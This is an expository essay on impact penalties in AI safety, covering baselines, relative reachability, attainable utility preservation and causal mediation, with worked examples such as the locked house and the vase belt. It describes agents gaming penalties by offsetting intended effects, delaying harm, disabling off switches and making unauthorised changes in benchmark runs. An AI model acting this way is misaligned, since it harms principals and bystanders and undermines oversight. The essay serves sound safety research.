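# Separating intended consequences from side effects in AI impact penalties

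## Why a penalty on impact must tell intended effects from side effects

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in an environment, such as a simulated room, a computer's file system or a building site. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to train agents, the designer writes the goal as a reward, a number that rises when the agent does what the designer wanted. The agent learns to make that number large and has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. An impact penalty is meant to protect all of those things at once. It reduces the reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, so that the agent prefers the less disruptive of two ways to do a job.

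*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues therefore sketched a penalty on changing the environment at all. In 2017, other researchers built small simulated environments to test for side effects. They then, as *HarvestBench* (2026) recounts, derived penalties from which states an agent can still reach and which other goals it could still attain.

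Most of these proposals fit one formula, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, set out in roughly this form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent has acted, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline b is the state against which the designer measures change, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d gives the distance between s and b, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that distance counts against the task reward. When λ is zero, the agent ignores its impact, and when λ is very high, it does nothing. An earlier version, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), caps the task reward but not the penalty, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh unlimited disruption.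 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still uses this form for language-model agents, scoring an action by its utility minus λ times its departure from a cautious default action.

### Why penalise change in general

Armstrong and Levinstein start by arguing that a list of forbidden harms has to lengthen with every new thing the agent becomes able to do. A weak system told to cure a patient's cancer will look for compounds that attack the tumour. A very powerful one could satisfy the same instruction by killing her and destroying every cell in her body, so the designer has to forbid killing, then imprisoning people, then making them unhappy or less free. A general penalty on impact would cover harms that nobody thought of, provided they are large.

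People have also arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on work by Rohin Shah and others, conclude that a penalty on large changes can roughly approximate all the designer's unstated wishes about the environment. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who helped design one of the best-known penalties, described the research programme on the podcast AXRP in 2021 as "minimalistic value alignment", in which an agent that does not do quite what people want would at least avoid catastrophe.

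Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that people who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is impactful. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about impact too, a cautious designer can treat an act as high-impact if anyone would see it that way, but no comparably simple rule settles disputes about what is good.

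The argument from the status quo has a gap, though. The principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts) sets a task because she wants some aspect of the present state to change, and for that aspect the presumption against change favours the wrong outcome.

### The house and the locked door

In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this gap into a problem with two halves. Someone asks an AI system to build a house for a homeless family. It should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials, and the designer would like it to avoid this without an explicit instruction. Yet the system must not avoid large effects across the board, because the house is supposed to have one: it should improve the family's position in life. Under a penalty on all change,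 the system may get a better score by building the house and then keeping the occupant out. (Taylor and colleagues make the operator the occupant at this step. The reasoning is the same for the family.)

Suppose that the finished house earns a reward of 10 and that λ is 1. The baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing and the family stays homeless. The family living in the house counts as a departure of 4 from that baseline, buying timber as 1, and stripping a neighbouring house as 5. The physical house counts as 0, because penalizing it would lower every plan's score equally.

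| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy timber, build, let the family move in | 10 | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Buy timber, build, lock the door | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Strip the neighbour, build, let the family move in | 10 | 4 + 5 | 1 |

The penalty partly works. It ranks building with bought timber well above stripping the neighbour's walls, even though nobody wrote a rule about neighbours. But it also ranks the locked house 4 points above the lived-in one, because it penalises the very benefit for which the principal wanted a house. Since the penalty treats intended effects and side effects alike, a fourth plan, in which the agent strips the neighbour's walls and also locks the door, scores 10 − 5 = 5, the same as the plan the principal had in mind.

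Adjusting λ does not help. The lived-in house built from bought timber scores 10 − 5λ and the locked one 10 − λ, so the locked house scores higher whenever λ is above zero, and at zero the neighbour has no protection. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the obvious way to tune such a system, which is to start with a penalty so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the invented example the failure is less noticeable, since the agent's first useful act as λ drops below 10 is to build a house and lock it.

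A designer could fix the problem with the lock by rewarding the agent only if the family is living in the house. But the family's new address may also help a parent find work or a child get into a better school. These are departures from the baseline too, so the agent would now gain by preventing them. Lindner and colleagues explain why the problem recurs. The consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, but in all but simple tasks no designer can assign a reward to each of them. The agent gets no reward for the consequences left out but is still penalized for them, so it gains by undoing them.

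Offsetting means acting to cancel an effect one has caused, and it isn't bad in itself. A robot that spills paint ought to mop it up. Locking the door is bad because it cancels a goal-entailed effect, meaning a change that comes with reaching the goal. If the penalty left out the family's occupancy as a goal-entailed effect, the lived-in house would score 9, the same as the locked one, and the agent would gain nothing by locking the door. The stripped neighbour would still count for 5. The formula therefore needs a way to separate goal-entailed effects from side effects, which are the other changes the agent causes, before it calculates the sum.

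One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the agent for shifting their probabilities. The penalty is meant to deter the agent from seizing power, which it could hardly do without disturbing many of the variables if there are enough of them. But some variables also shift when a homeless family moves into a house or a neighbour loses a roof, and a measure of distance alone records the size of each shift without distinguishing intended effects from side effects.

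### Larger cases

The defect in the house example becomes lethal in larger tasks. Suppose an agent is told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. A successful cure lowers the world's death rate, which is a very large departure from a baseline in which cancer goes on killing people. The agent can reduce that departure by killing about as many people as the cure saves, which keeps the annual number of deaths constant.

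Exempting everything that results from the completed task may also exempt harmful side effects. For example, an agent might be tasked with painting all cars pink. People will be surprised to see that their cars have changed colour, and a sensible penalty should not push the agent to cloud their eyesight to prevent this. But the agent might paint the cars with self-replicating machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is covered and consume bystanders. The surprise and the deaths both result from the painting and occur after it is finished, so an exemption broad enough to cover the surprise may also cover the deaths.

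The exemption could perhaps be limited to effects that typically accompany that sort of task, but it would then also cover harmful side effects when they are typical. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people noticing, and very few lead to replicating machines, so the rule works in that case. But an agent told to shut down a nuclear power plant might do it in a way that releases radioactivity. Even if shutdowns typically released some, the principal would want the agent to err towards releasing none.

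### Drawing the line by hand, or by moral quality

For a narrow enough job, people can list the changes they permit, as evaluators of language-model agents already do. Reinforcement learning researchers have put side-effect penalties into the agent's objective, but for language-model agents, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with an explicit set of authorised changes, so permission to move one meeting, for instance, did not include permission to cancel the whole series. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the rules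 allowed no change until the agent had asked for clarification. Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included unauthorised changes.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for coding agents, testing separately for one designated harm in each task. In one task, the user wanted a script that would append one file's contents to another and could run again without appending them twice. An agent met that requirement by emptying the source file. Across the benchmark, frontier agents completed about 95% of the tasks but only 37% without the designated harm. The 37% figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the benchmark includes only tasks that had already triggered the harm in other, weaker agents. The results still show that an agent can fully satisfy a request and do damage in the same run, which is the situation the impact penalty was meant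 for.

These tests work because someone separated intended effects from side effects in advance for each task, in a setting with few objects and few possible operations. A short list of permitted effects might work in more complex settings. A principal could allow the cancer cure to make people healthier and the population larger, and ask the agent to minimise all other effects. But the penalty was appealing because it seemed able to handle effects nobody had anticipated, and it is as hard to anticipate all the good consequences as all the bad ones.

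The other shortcut is to exempt good changes and penalise bad ones. This gives the right result in every case above, and Armstrong and Levinstein agree that people really want low negative impact, not low impact overall. But they argue that nobody can successfully define the negative impacts ahead of time. A penalty that spared changes according to their moral quality would need such a definition, so somebody would have to supply, or the agent would have to learn, an account of what is good for families, neighbours and bystanders that holds up in situations nobody foresaw. If that account were complete, the designer could put it straight into the reward. Naiff and Goel similarly observe that a complete reward function would already assign suitable negative values to unintended side effects, which would make a separate penalty unnecessary. A value-free penalty was meant to avoid the difficulty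 of judging whether a change was good by measuring only how much changed, and an exemption by moral quality brings that difficulty back.

The distinction between intended effects and side effects must therefore depend on something other than whether an effect is good, or the penalty cannot be value-free. The simplest candidate is the definition Krakovna gave in her AXRP interview, that a side effect is an impact the agent did not need in order to achieve its objective. Taylor and colleagues suggested looking at causal structure instead and exempting whatever the achieved goal itself causes. The legal doctrine of proximate cause, which limits how far along a chain of causes a person is responsible for the resulting harm, might also apply to agents. Foreseeability, a related legal idea, would hold the agent responsible only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position would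 have expected. Many moral philosophers distinguish what someone aims at, as an end or as a means, from what she merely knows will follow. The remaining view is that no such distinction can work without information about what people value. Krakovna leans towards this view, and told AXRP that an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible.

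## First view: side effects are the changes the task did not need

Krakovna's definition seems to require deciding, for every effect, whether the task needed it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argued that a penalty can work without such decisions. They compared two tasks. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. By default, the agent irreversibly breaks something in both tasks. But it can reach B without breaking the vase by taking a little longer, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs.

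Suppose the detour reduces the reward by 1 point, the omelette earns 50, and a broken vase and the broken eggs each count as a change of size 5. The agent walks round the vase if 5λ is more than 1, and makes the omelette if 5λ is less than 50. Any λ between 0.2 and 10 therefore gives the right behaviour in both tasks, even though the penalty is the same for the vase and the eggs. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette, however large its reward.

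This view is attractive because the reward specifies what to do and the penalty applies to all change, so only the changes that the task needs are worth the penalty. "Needed" is then a matter of degree, since an agent will break the vase if the detour around it is long enough, but people make that kind of trade-off too.

For the pricing to work, a larger disruption has to cost more. Some earlier methods penalised the agent for losing its way back to the starting state, and under those it paid the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts lost options:

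d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, decreases as the number of steps needed grows, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The sum adds up the losses of access to all states in S compared with the baseline b, ignoring gains. Breaking a vase cuts the agent off from every state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases cuts it off from many more.

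### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

The formula does not specify b, and researchers have mostly considered three candidates. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues built two small simulated worlds, or gridworlds, that distinguish these baselines.

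In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it disturbs the dish. Measured against the starting state, eaten sushi is a lost option, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Under both inaction baselines the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent pays nothing for the empty belt and leaves the dish alone. (What people do in reaction to the agent is harder to assign, as a comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* pointed out, and the legal idea of proximate cause bears on that.)

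The other belt carries a vase, which will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the vase off and leaves it off, because the vase was intact at the start. Under initial inaction, the vase would have broken by now, so the agent is penalized for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is the same problem as in the locked house example. Under stepwise inaction, a vase that is off the belt stays off if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

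When Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in these worlds, they scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 on the sushi belt. With initial inaction and a discount for distant states, it scored 0 on the vase belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98, so the badly chosen baselines caused the failures. Relative reachability with stepwise inaction did well on both belts and in a third world, where the agent had to push a box aside without jamming it in a corner. The unpenalised agent scored 0 in that third world.

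For each combination, though, the experimenters chose the λ with the best average on a hidden score reflecting what the designer really wanted. The results therefore show that a suitable λ exists in these worlds, but a designer without that score could still miss it.

### The open door and the red light

For a while, stepwise inaction seemed to be the best baseline, but it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing afterwards. When the vase lands, the baseline therefore also contains a broken vase, and the agent isn't penalized for the breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would happen if the agent stopped acting. The penalty compares a rollout from the state after the action with a rollout from the baseline, so it counts the breakage when the agent lets go of the vase.

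*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this remedy misses. An agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door would not reduce that penalty and the agent leaves it open. Initial inaction instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left, the door is shut and the vase is whole, so the agent closes the door behind it.

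Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gave a worse case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post from the same year. An agent drives along a straight road and earns its reward at the far end. After it accelerates, the car keeps moving unless the agent intervenes. The car is approaching a red light and a pedestrian who is crossing the road. The initial-inaction agent stops. The stepwise agent was already penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so running the light adds no further penalty, and stopping would probably add one.

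In the door and red-light examples the starting state and the initial-inaction state are the same, so those two baselines agree there. Across the four cases the agent behaves as follows:

| Case | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Takes the customer's dish (wrong) | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase belt | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back (wrong) | Saves the vase |
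| Open door | Closes the door | Closes the door | Leaves it open (wrong) |
| Red light | Stops | Stops | Hits the pedestrian (wrong) |

No column is right in every case. The problem is offsetting, which the initial inaction baseline encourages and the stepwise inaction baseline does not. Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt are both offsetting. Vika argued that people want the door closed because opening it was only a means of leaving the house, but want the vase left alone because saving it was the purpose of the task. A designer choosing between the two baselines must therefore already know which effects belong to the task, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

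The definition itself handles these cases better than the baselines do. The agent needed to open the door but did not need to leave it open, so the definition correctly counts the draught as a side effect. With the vase, the answer depends on what "objective" means. If the objective is the reward as written, 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, then the vase's survival afterwards is unnecessary and counts as a side effect. Its survival counts as needed only if the objective is what the designer intended.

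### Putting the task's effects into the reward

Krakovna's solution is to make the written objective match what the designer has in mind. She would keep the initial-inaction baseline, let the agent offset whatever it likes, and have the reward protect the effects that matter. The designer would reward the agent at every step at which the vase is whole, rather than once for removing it. Suppose each such step earns 1 point and the whole vase counts as a departure of size 1 from the baseline. By putting the vase back, the agent would avoid a penalty of λ per step but lose 1 point of reward, so it leaves the vase alone as long as λ is below 1. Krakovna thought it was fair to ask this of the designer, because the reward is supposed to specify what counts as completing the task.

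If the designer cannot write such a reward, the post offers a fallback for tasks where rewards are rare. The inaction baseline restarts each time the agent receives a reward. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt and received the 50 points, the baseline is a world where the agent stops there and the vase is whole. On the way to the store, the agent has not yet received a reward, so the baseline is still the house with its door shut. This hybrid gets all four cases in the table right.

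In a 2021 interview, AXRP host Daniel Filan put a harder case to Krakovna. Suppose an AI system makes a cure for cancer, and people live longer and do things with the extra years. Or suppose it invents something like the internet that others build on. Almost all the value of a general-purpose tool lies in what people later do with it, and an agent might technically produce the tool while making sure that nobody could use it. Filan doubted that a designer could write all those good consequences into a reward. Krakovna agreed that the downstream benefits are difficult to specify and said "it can be hard to disentangle from side effects". She contrasted them with pollution from a nuclear power plant the agent has built, which also follows a finished task but which the agent ought to clean up. She suggested that telling the two apart might take some information about human preferences, mentioned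 restarting the baseline on completion as another possibility, and called all of this "a bit hacky".

The restart helps with part of Filan's case. If the baseline begins again when the cure is ready, the patients who live longer afterwards also live longer in the comparison world, so the agent gains nothing by killing them at that point. But Krakovna's hybrid still needs rollouts at the moment of restarting, or the agent could delay any harm until after the restart and avoid the penalty. A rollout that counts the delayed pollution also counts the delayed recoveries, so the agent would do better with a cure that stops working as soon as the reward has arrived. Without the rollouts, the agent has no reason to sabotage the cure or to avoid the pollution.

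Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to rewarding an agent in every state where the task remains done. First, such states can contain side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue those states regardless of the damage. Second, many tasks have no moment of completion and give reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline.

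Krakovna was not satisfied with the initial inaction baseline either. She told AXRP that the longer an agent has been running, the less the present world resembles the one in which it never acted, and the less relevant the comparison becomes. She thought there might be no elegant answer.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed another approach, attainable utility preservation. While relative reachability measures which states the agent can still reach, Turner's penalty measures how well the agent could pursue each of a set of goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. It compares the agent's prospects after each action with its prospects after doing nothing, and adds up the differences, counting gains as well as losses. Making one paperclip hardly changes what else the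 agent could do. Turning the planet into paperclips uses up what every other goal would need, and seizing control of a laboratory would raise the agent's prospects on almost all the goals, so both incur large penalties.

Penalising gains as well as losses can help people keep control of an agent. In a further test from 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave agents the option of disabling their own off switch. With the initial-inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost options or lost prospects disabled the switch, while agents also penalised for gains did not. They added that penalising gains can hinder changes people want.

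Turner's penalty measures changes in what the agent itself could go on to achieve, so many of a task's effects on other people add little to it. A family moving into a house barely changes what the robot that built it could go on to achieve, so the robot has little to gain by locking them out. But harm to other people can also add little to the penalty. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner accepted that the penalty would not register vases breaking on the other side of the planet. He saw the main purpose of impact measures as stopping very capable systems from seizing power, and avoiding ordinary side effects as a separate aim. For the first purpose, it may not matter much that the penalty doesn't distinguish between a family moving in and a stranger's vase breaking.

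Turner's method also rules out offsetting after the fact. It penalizes each action separately, and since the penalties are never negative, no later action can reduce the total. The 2018 post lists this among the method's successes. Neither Turner in that post nor Krakovna in her work that year considered that some offsetting might be desirable, such as closing a door the agent had opened.

A cleverer agent could still offset its impact in advance. If it expects people to react strongly to its plan, it might take early steps to dampen the reaction. It might also delay an impact until after the penalty period ends. Turner's answer was a test called intent verification, which checks whether each action, ignoring the penalty, makes the agent's original goal more attainable than doing nothing would. If it doesn't, the action presumably serves only to lower the penalty, so the test adds 1.01 to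 the action's penalty. Utilities in this scheme range from 0 to 1, so this addition is enough to make the action not worth taking.

Of the proposals in this family, this one comes closest to judging actions by their purpose. It correctly blocks locking the finished house, which does nothing to get the house built, and putting the vase back, which does nothing to save it. But it also blocks closing the front door, which does not get the agent to the store any sooner, and mopping up spilt paint, which does not get the wall painted. The test identifies actions that do not serve the goal, but it cannot distinguish cancelling the task's intended effect from cancelling damage done along the way.

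Intent verification also depends on how finely the designer divides up the agent's behaviour. If "go to the store and buy food" is a single action, the agent can hide some offsetting inside it and still pass. For such cases, Turner suggested allowing only the best or nearly best actions for the original goal, and having the agent stop when they become too disruptive. But in the first example, the nearly best way across the room might go straight through the vase. Turner conceded that even the milder version might be too strict, but preferred that to one that was too lax.

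### Letting a chosen effect through

Armstrong and Levinstein had instead looked for ways to exempt one specific effect from the penalty, because they thought designers could say what they want more reliably than what they fear. Their baseline is the world in which the AI system was never switched on.

The easiest exemption from the penalty to arrange is for the system's output. If that output is a message, the designers have a random generator send a message when the system stays off, and they compare worlds in which the same message went out. The message's effects then occur in both worlds and are not penalized, while anything the system does by another route still is. The penalty does not restrain the message, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message could be very dangerous.

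A subtler version compares worlds in which the task has succeeded. For example, a system gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty then compares the world in which the system's advice made them rich with one in which a lucky random tip did. The consequences of being rich occur in both, so the system has no reason to prevent them, and nobody has to list them. In the house example, the comparison would be with a world in which the family got a house by some other means, so the parent's new job would not be penalized. This deals with Filan's worry better than any of the three baselines does.

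This approach works only for successes that could plausibly have happened anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the system to be not too unlikely. Their example is picking the best performer out of a thousand stocks, where a random pick succeeds one time in a thousand. They describe the system as a "probability pump" that makes an already possible outcome more likely. The approach fails for a cure for cancer, because a random message has practically no chance of containing one, and a world in which it did would be too strange to serve as a standard of normality.

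Their last device splits the task between two systems. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One system, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and the other, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate changes very little, and both systems supply one. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid, but neither system can do anything that would have a large effect by itself. The scheme fails if the systems can notice each other, because each has to act as though the other were off while seeing that it is on. The designers have also decided beforehand which large effect to allow and built the arrangement around it.

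### From gridworlds to language-model agents

In the 2020 paper that introduced the open door, Krakovna and colleagues also tried to explain why side effects matter: people will want other things done in the same place later. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for remaining able to carry out a range of possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. With only this reward added, the agent would take food away from a person about to eat it, because some future task might involve the food. To prevent this, they added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent would need n steps for a future task and the reference agent would need n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of the two, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The real agent cannot earn more by beating the reference agent, so it has no reason to take the food. In worlds without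 chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

In the gridworld tests, an agent without any such reward caused one side effect per episode when a vase or a single box stood in its way, and two or three when it had to collect coins among two or three boxes. A reward for reversibility prevented only the side effect on the vase. The future-task agent with the reference agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. In that world, a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode instead of three. The tests did not include the vase on the belt, where the paper's recommended baseline, initial inaction, gives the wrong result.

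As far as Krakovna knew, SafeLife was the most complex setting in which anyone had tried an impact measure by 2021. It is a collection of larger grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. She told AXRP that the results were encouraging, but that nobody had yet shown an agent walking around the vases in a realistic room.

More recent work reuses parts of these methods but does not settle which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because it guarantees that the agent is not penalized for doing nothing. The same guarantee lets the agent on its way to the store leave the door open without penalty. Overman and Bayati build on attainable utility preservation for language-model agents. Their method lets the designer replace Turner's goals with any scoring function, and it adjusts λ as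 the agent works, with a mathematical guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limit. This is a real advance on guessing λ, but the house would have stayed locked at any value of λ.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty applied only to harmful favours reduced the share of favours set up as traps that harmed the team from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also suppressed some of the help. Agents granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%), and those asking for help succeeded less often by the same margin. Automatic feedback about the later errors an action had caused seemed to work better, with agents continuing to help but choosing safer ways to do it.

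*Ajar* (2026), a benchmark for defences that restrict which tools an agent may use, borrows the idea of size. It weights each forbidden operation by whether anyone can undo it and by how far its effects reach, citing relative reachability for the measure of reach. Operations that a task may use have a weight of zero, and the benchmark fixes the list of these for each task before assigning any weights.

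## Second view: exempt whatever follows from achieving the goal

In recent benchmarks, people list the permitted changes for each task in advance. Taylor and colleagues hoped that an agent could instead work out the exemptions from its own causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the values of its causes. The agent can predict the effects of an intervention by fixing one variable's value and recomputing the rest. Taylor and colleagues suggested defining follow-on effects as those causally downstream of achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live once the house is finished. The agent would then look for a plan that has these effects and few others.

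The suggestion takes up a single paragraph of their agenda, and they hedged it by saying that follow-on effects are likely to be intended and other effects unintended, but that the match is imperfect. One advantage over putting the task's benefits into the reward is that the rule exempts benefits the designer didn't foresee, such as the parent finding work because the family has a house. It also doesn't require judging whether an effect is good.

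### Splitting an effect at the goal

To apply the rule, the agent has to separate the part of a plan's effect that runs through the goal from the part that does not. Statisticians call this mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates it with a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill lowers that risk by preventing pregnancies. A researcher who wants to know the pill's direct effect has to separate the two routes.

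In the agent's case, the plan takes the place of the pill and the goal takes the place of pregnancy. Let Y(p, g) be the value of some variable Y if the agent follows plan p while the goal variable is set to g. Let 0 stand for doing nothing, and G(p) for the value that plan p would give the goal variable. Pearl's definitions then become:

total effect = Y(p, G(p)) − Y(0, G(0))

direct effect = Y(p, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))

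indirect effect = Y(0, G(p)) − Y(0, G(0))

The simplest way to exempt follow-on effects is to penalise only direct effects. The direct effect is what changes when the agent carries out its plan but the goal stays as it would have been without the agent, so none of it comes through the goal. The indirect effect is what changes when the agent does nothing and the goal is achieved anyway.

In the house example, the goal variable is 1 if the house stands, and Y is 1 if the family lives in it. When the agent builds with bought timber and lets the family in, the total effect on Y is 1. If we hold the goal at 0, the agent still buys the timber, does the work and leaves the door open, but no house results and the family stays homeless. The direct effect on Y is therefore 0, and the agent no longer loses 4 points for the family living there. It still loses 1 point for the timber, which it buys whether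 or not a house results, so the plan scores 10 − 1 = 9.

If the agent locks the door, the family is homeless with or without the plan, so the total and direct effects on Y are both 0. This plan also loses 1 point for timber and scores 9.

The exemption has raised the score of the plan the principal wanted from 5 to 9, and the agent no longer gains by locking the door. But the two plans are now tied, so a small difference in convenience, such as the extra step of handing over a key, could determine which one the agent chooses.

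### Subtracting the goal's contribution instead

The agent could also calculate the indirect effect and subtract it from the total. In a linear model, where effects simply add up, this gives the direct effect again. In general, it follows from a theorem of Pearl's that the subtraction gives something else:

Y(p, G(p)) − Y(0, G(p))

This view compares the world in which the agent acts and achieves the goal with one in which the agent did nothing and the house stands anyway. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls this difference the total natural direct effect, and calls the version in which the goal is unachieved in both worlds the pure natural direct effect.

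The two differ for the locked house. The family moves into any house that is standing and unlocked. The agent's plan keeps them out, so when the goal is held fixed as achieved, the effect on occupancy is −1 and the agent loses 4 points. Locking the door now scores 5 and leaving it open scores 9, so the agent has a reason to let the family in.

The gap arises because the lock and the house interact. The lock keeps people out only if the house exists. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's method for separating out this kind of remainder, which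 is called a mediated interaction. For the locked house, the mediated interaction is −1. The penalty's designer has to decide whether to exempt it along with the goal's effects or penalize the agent for it.

Researchers who study agents' behaviour already make such splits. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) measures the direct effect of one step in an AI agent's run by changing that step and keeping all later actions as they originally were. It counts the rest of the effect, including any interaction, as mediated. This convention seems reasonable for explaining a run's outcome, but it would be dangerous as a rule for exemptions because it would excuse any damage that requires the goal to be achieved first.

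The table gives scores for five plans, with λ at 1 as before and a collapse of the house onto the family counted as a change of size 6.

| Plan | All change penalised | Goal held undone | Goal held achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy timber, build, let the family in | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Buy timber, build, lock the door | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Strip the neighbour, build, let the family in | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Buy timber on credit, build, let the family in, then strip the neighbour to pay for it | 0 | 9 | 4 |
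| Buy timber, build badly, let the family in, house collapses | −1 | 9 | 3 |

If we assume the goal is not achieved, four of the five plans score the same. The rule penalises an agent that strips the neighbour's house before building, but not one that does so afterwards, because in a world where the house is never finished, the agent never reaches that step. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by delaying its damage until it has achieved the goal.

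Taylor and colleagues anticipated the collapse, giving it as an example of a follow-on effect that nobody intends. Their example of a tolerable effect that doesn't follow from achieving the goal was money spent on materials. They suggested that the agent ask the operator about both kinds of effect. This could work if the agent predicts the collapse, but the agent would have to ask about exempt effects as well as penalised ones, so the exemption would not reduce the number of questions.

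The two exceptions also make each other worse. Because the agent loses points for using timber but not for a collapse, using half the timber raises its score from 9 to 9.5, even if the house falls down as a result.

When the comparison world holds the goal achieved, the plan the principal wanted ranks first, with no ties. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a lucky stock tip, except that the success need not be one that chance could have produced. In a causal model, a designer can set the goal variable to 1 even when the goal is a cancer cure. But setting "a house stands" to 1 does not specify which house. If the house in the comparison world is as badly built as the agent's, both houses collapse and the collapse is again exempt.

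### Pink cars and ambiguous goals

Spirtes and Scheines give a medical example of this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, researchers want to know how total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A patient with medium total cholesterol has a 0.8 chance of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 0.1 chance if LDL is low and HDL is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, and warn that a clinical trial would give one number with no sign that it depended on how the doctors had lowered the cholesterol.

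Similarly, in the self-replicating paint case, which effects are exempt depends on the choice of goal variable. Suppose the variable is "the car carries this paint", where the paint consists of replicating machines. The owners' surprise and the bystanders' deaths are then both exempt, because neither would happen if the car never got the paint.

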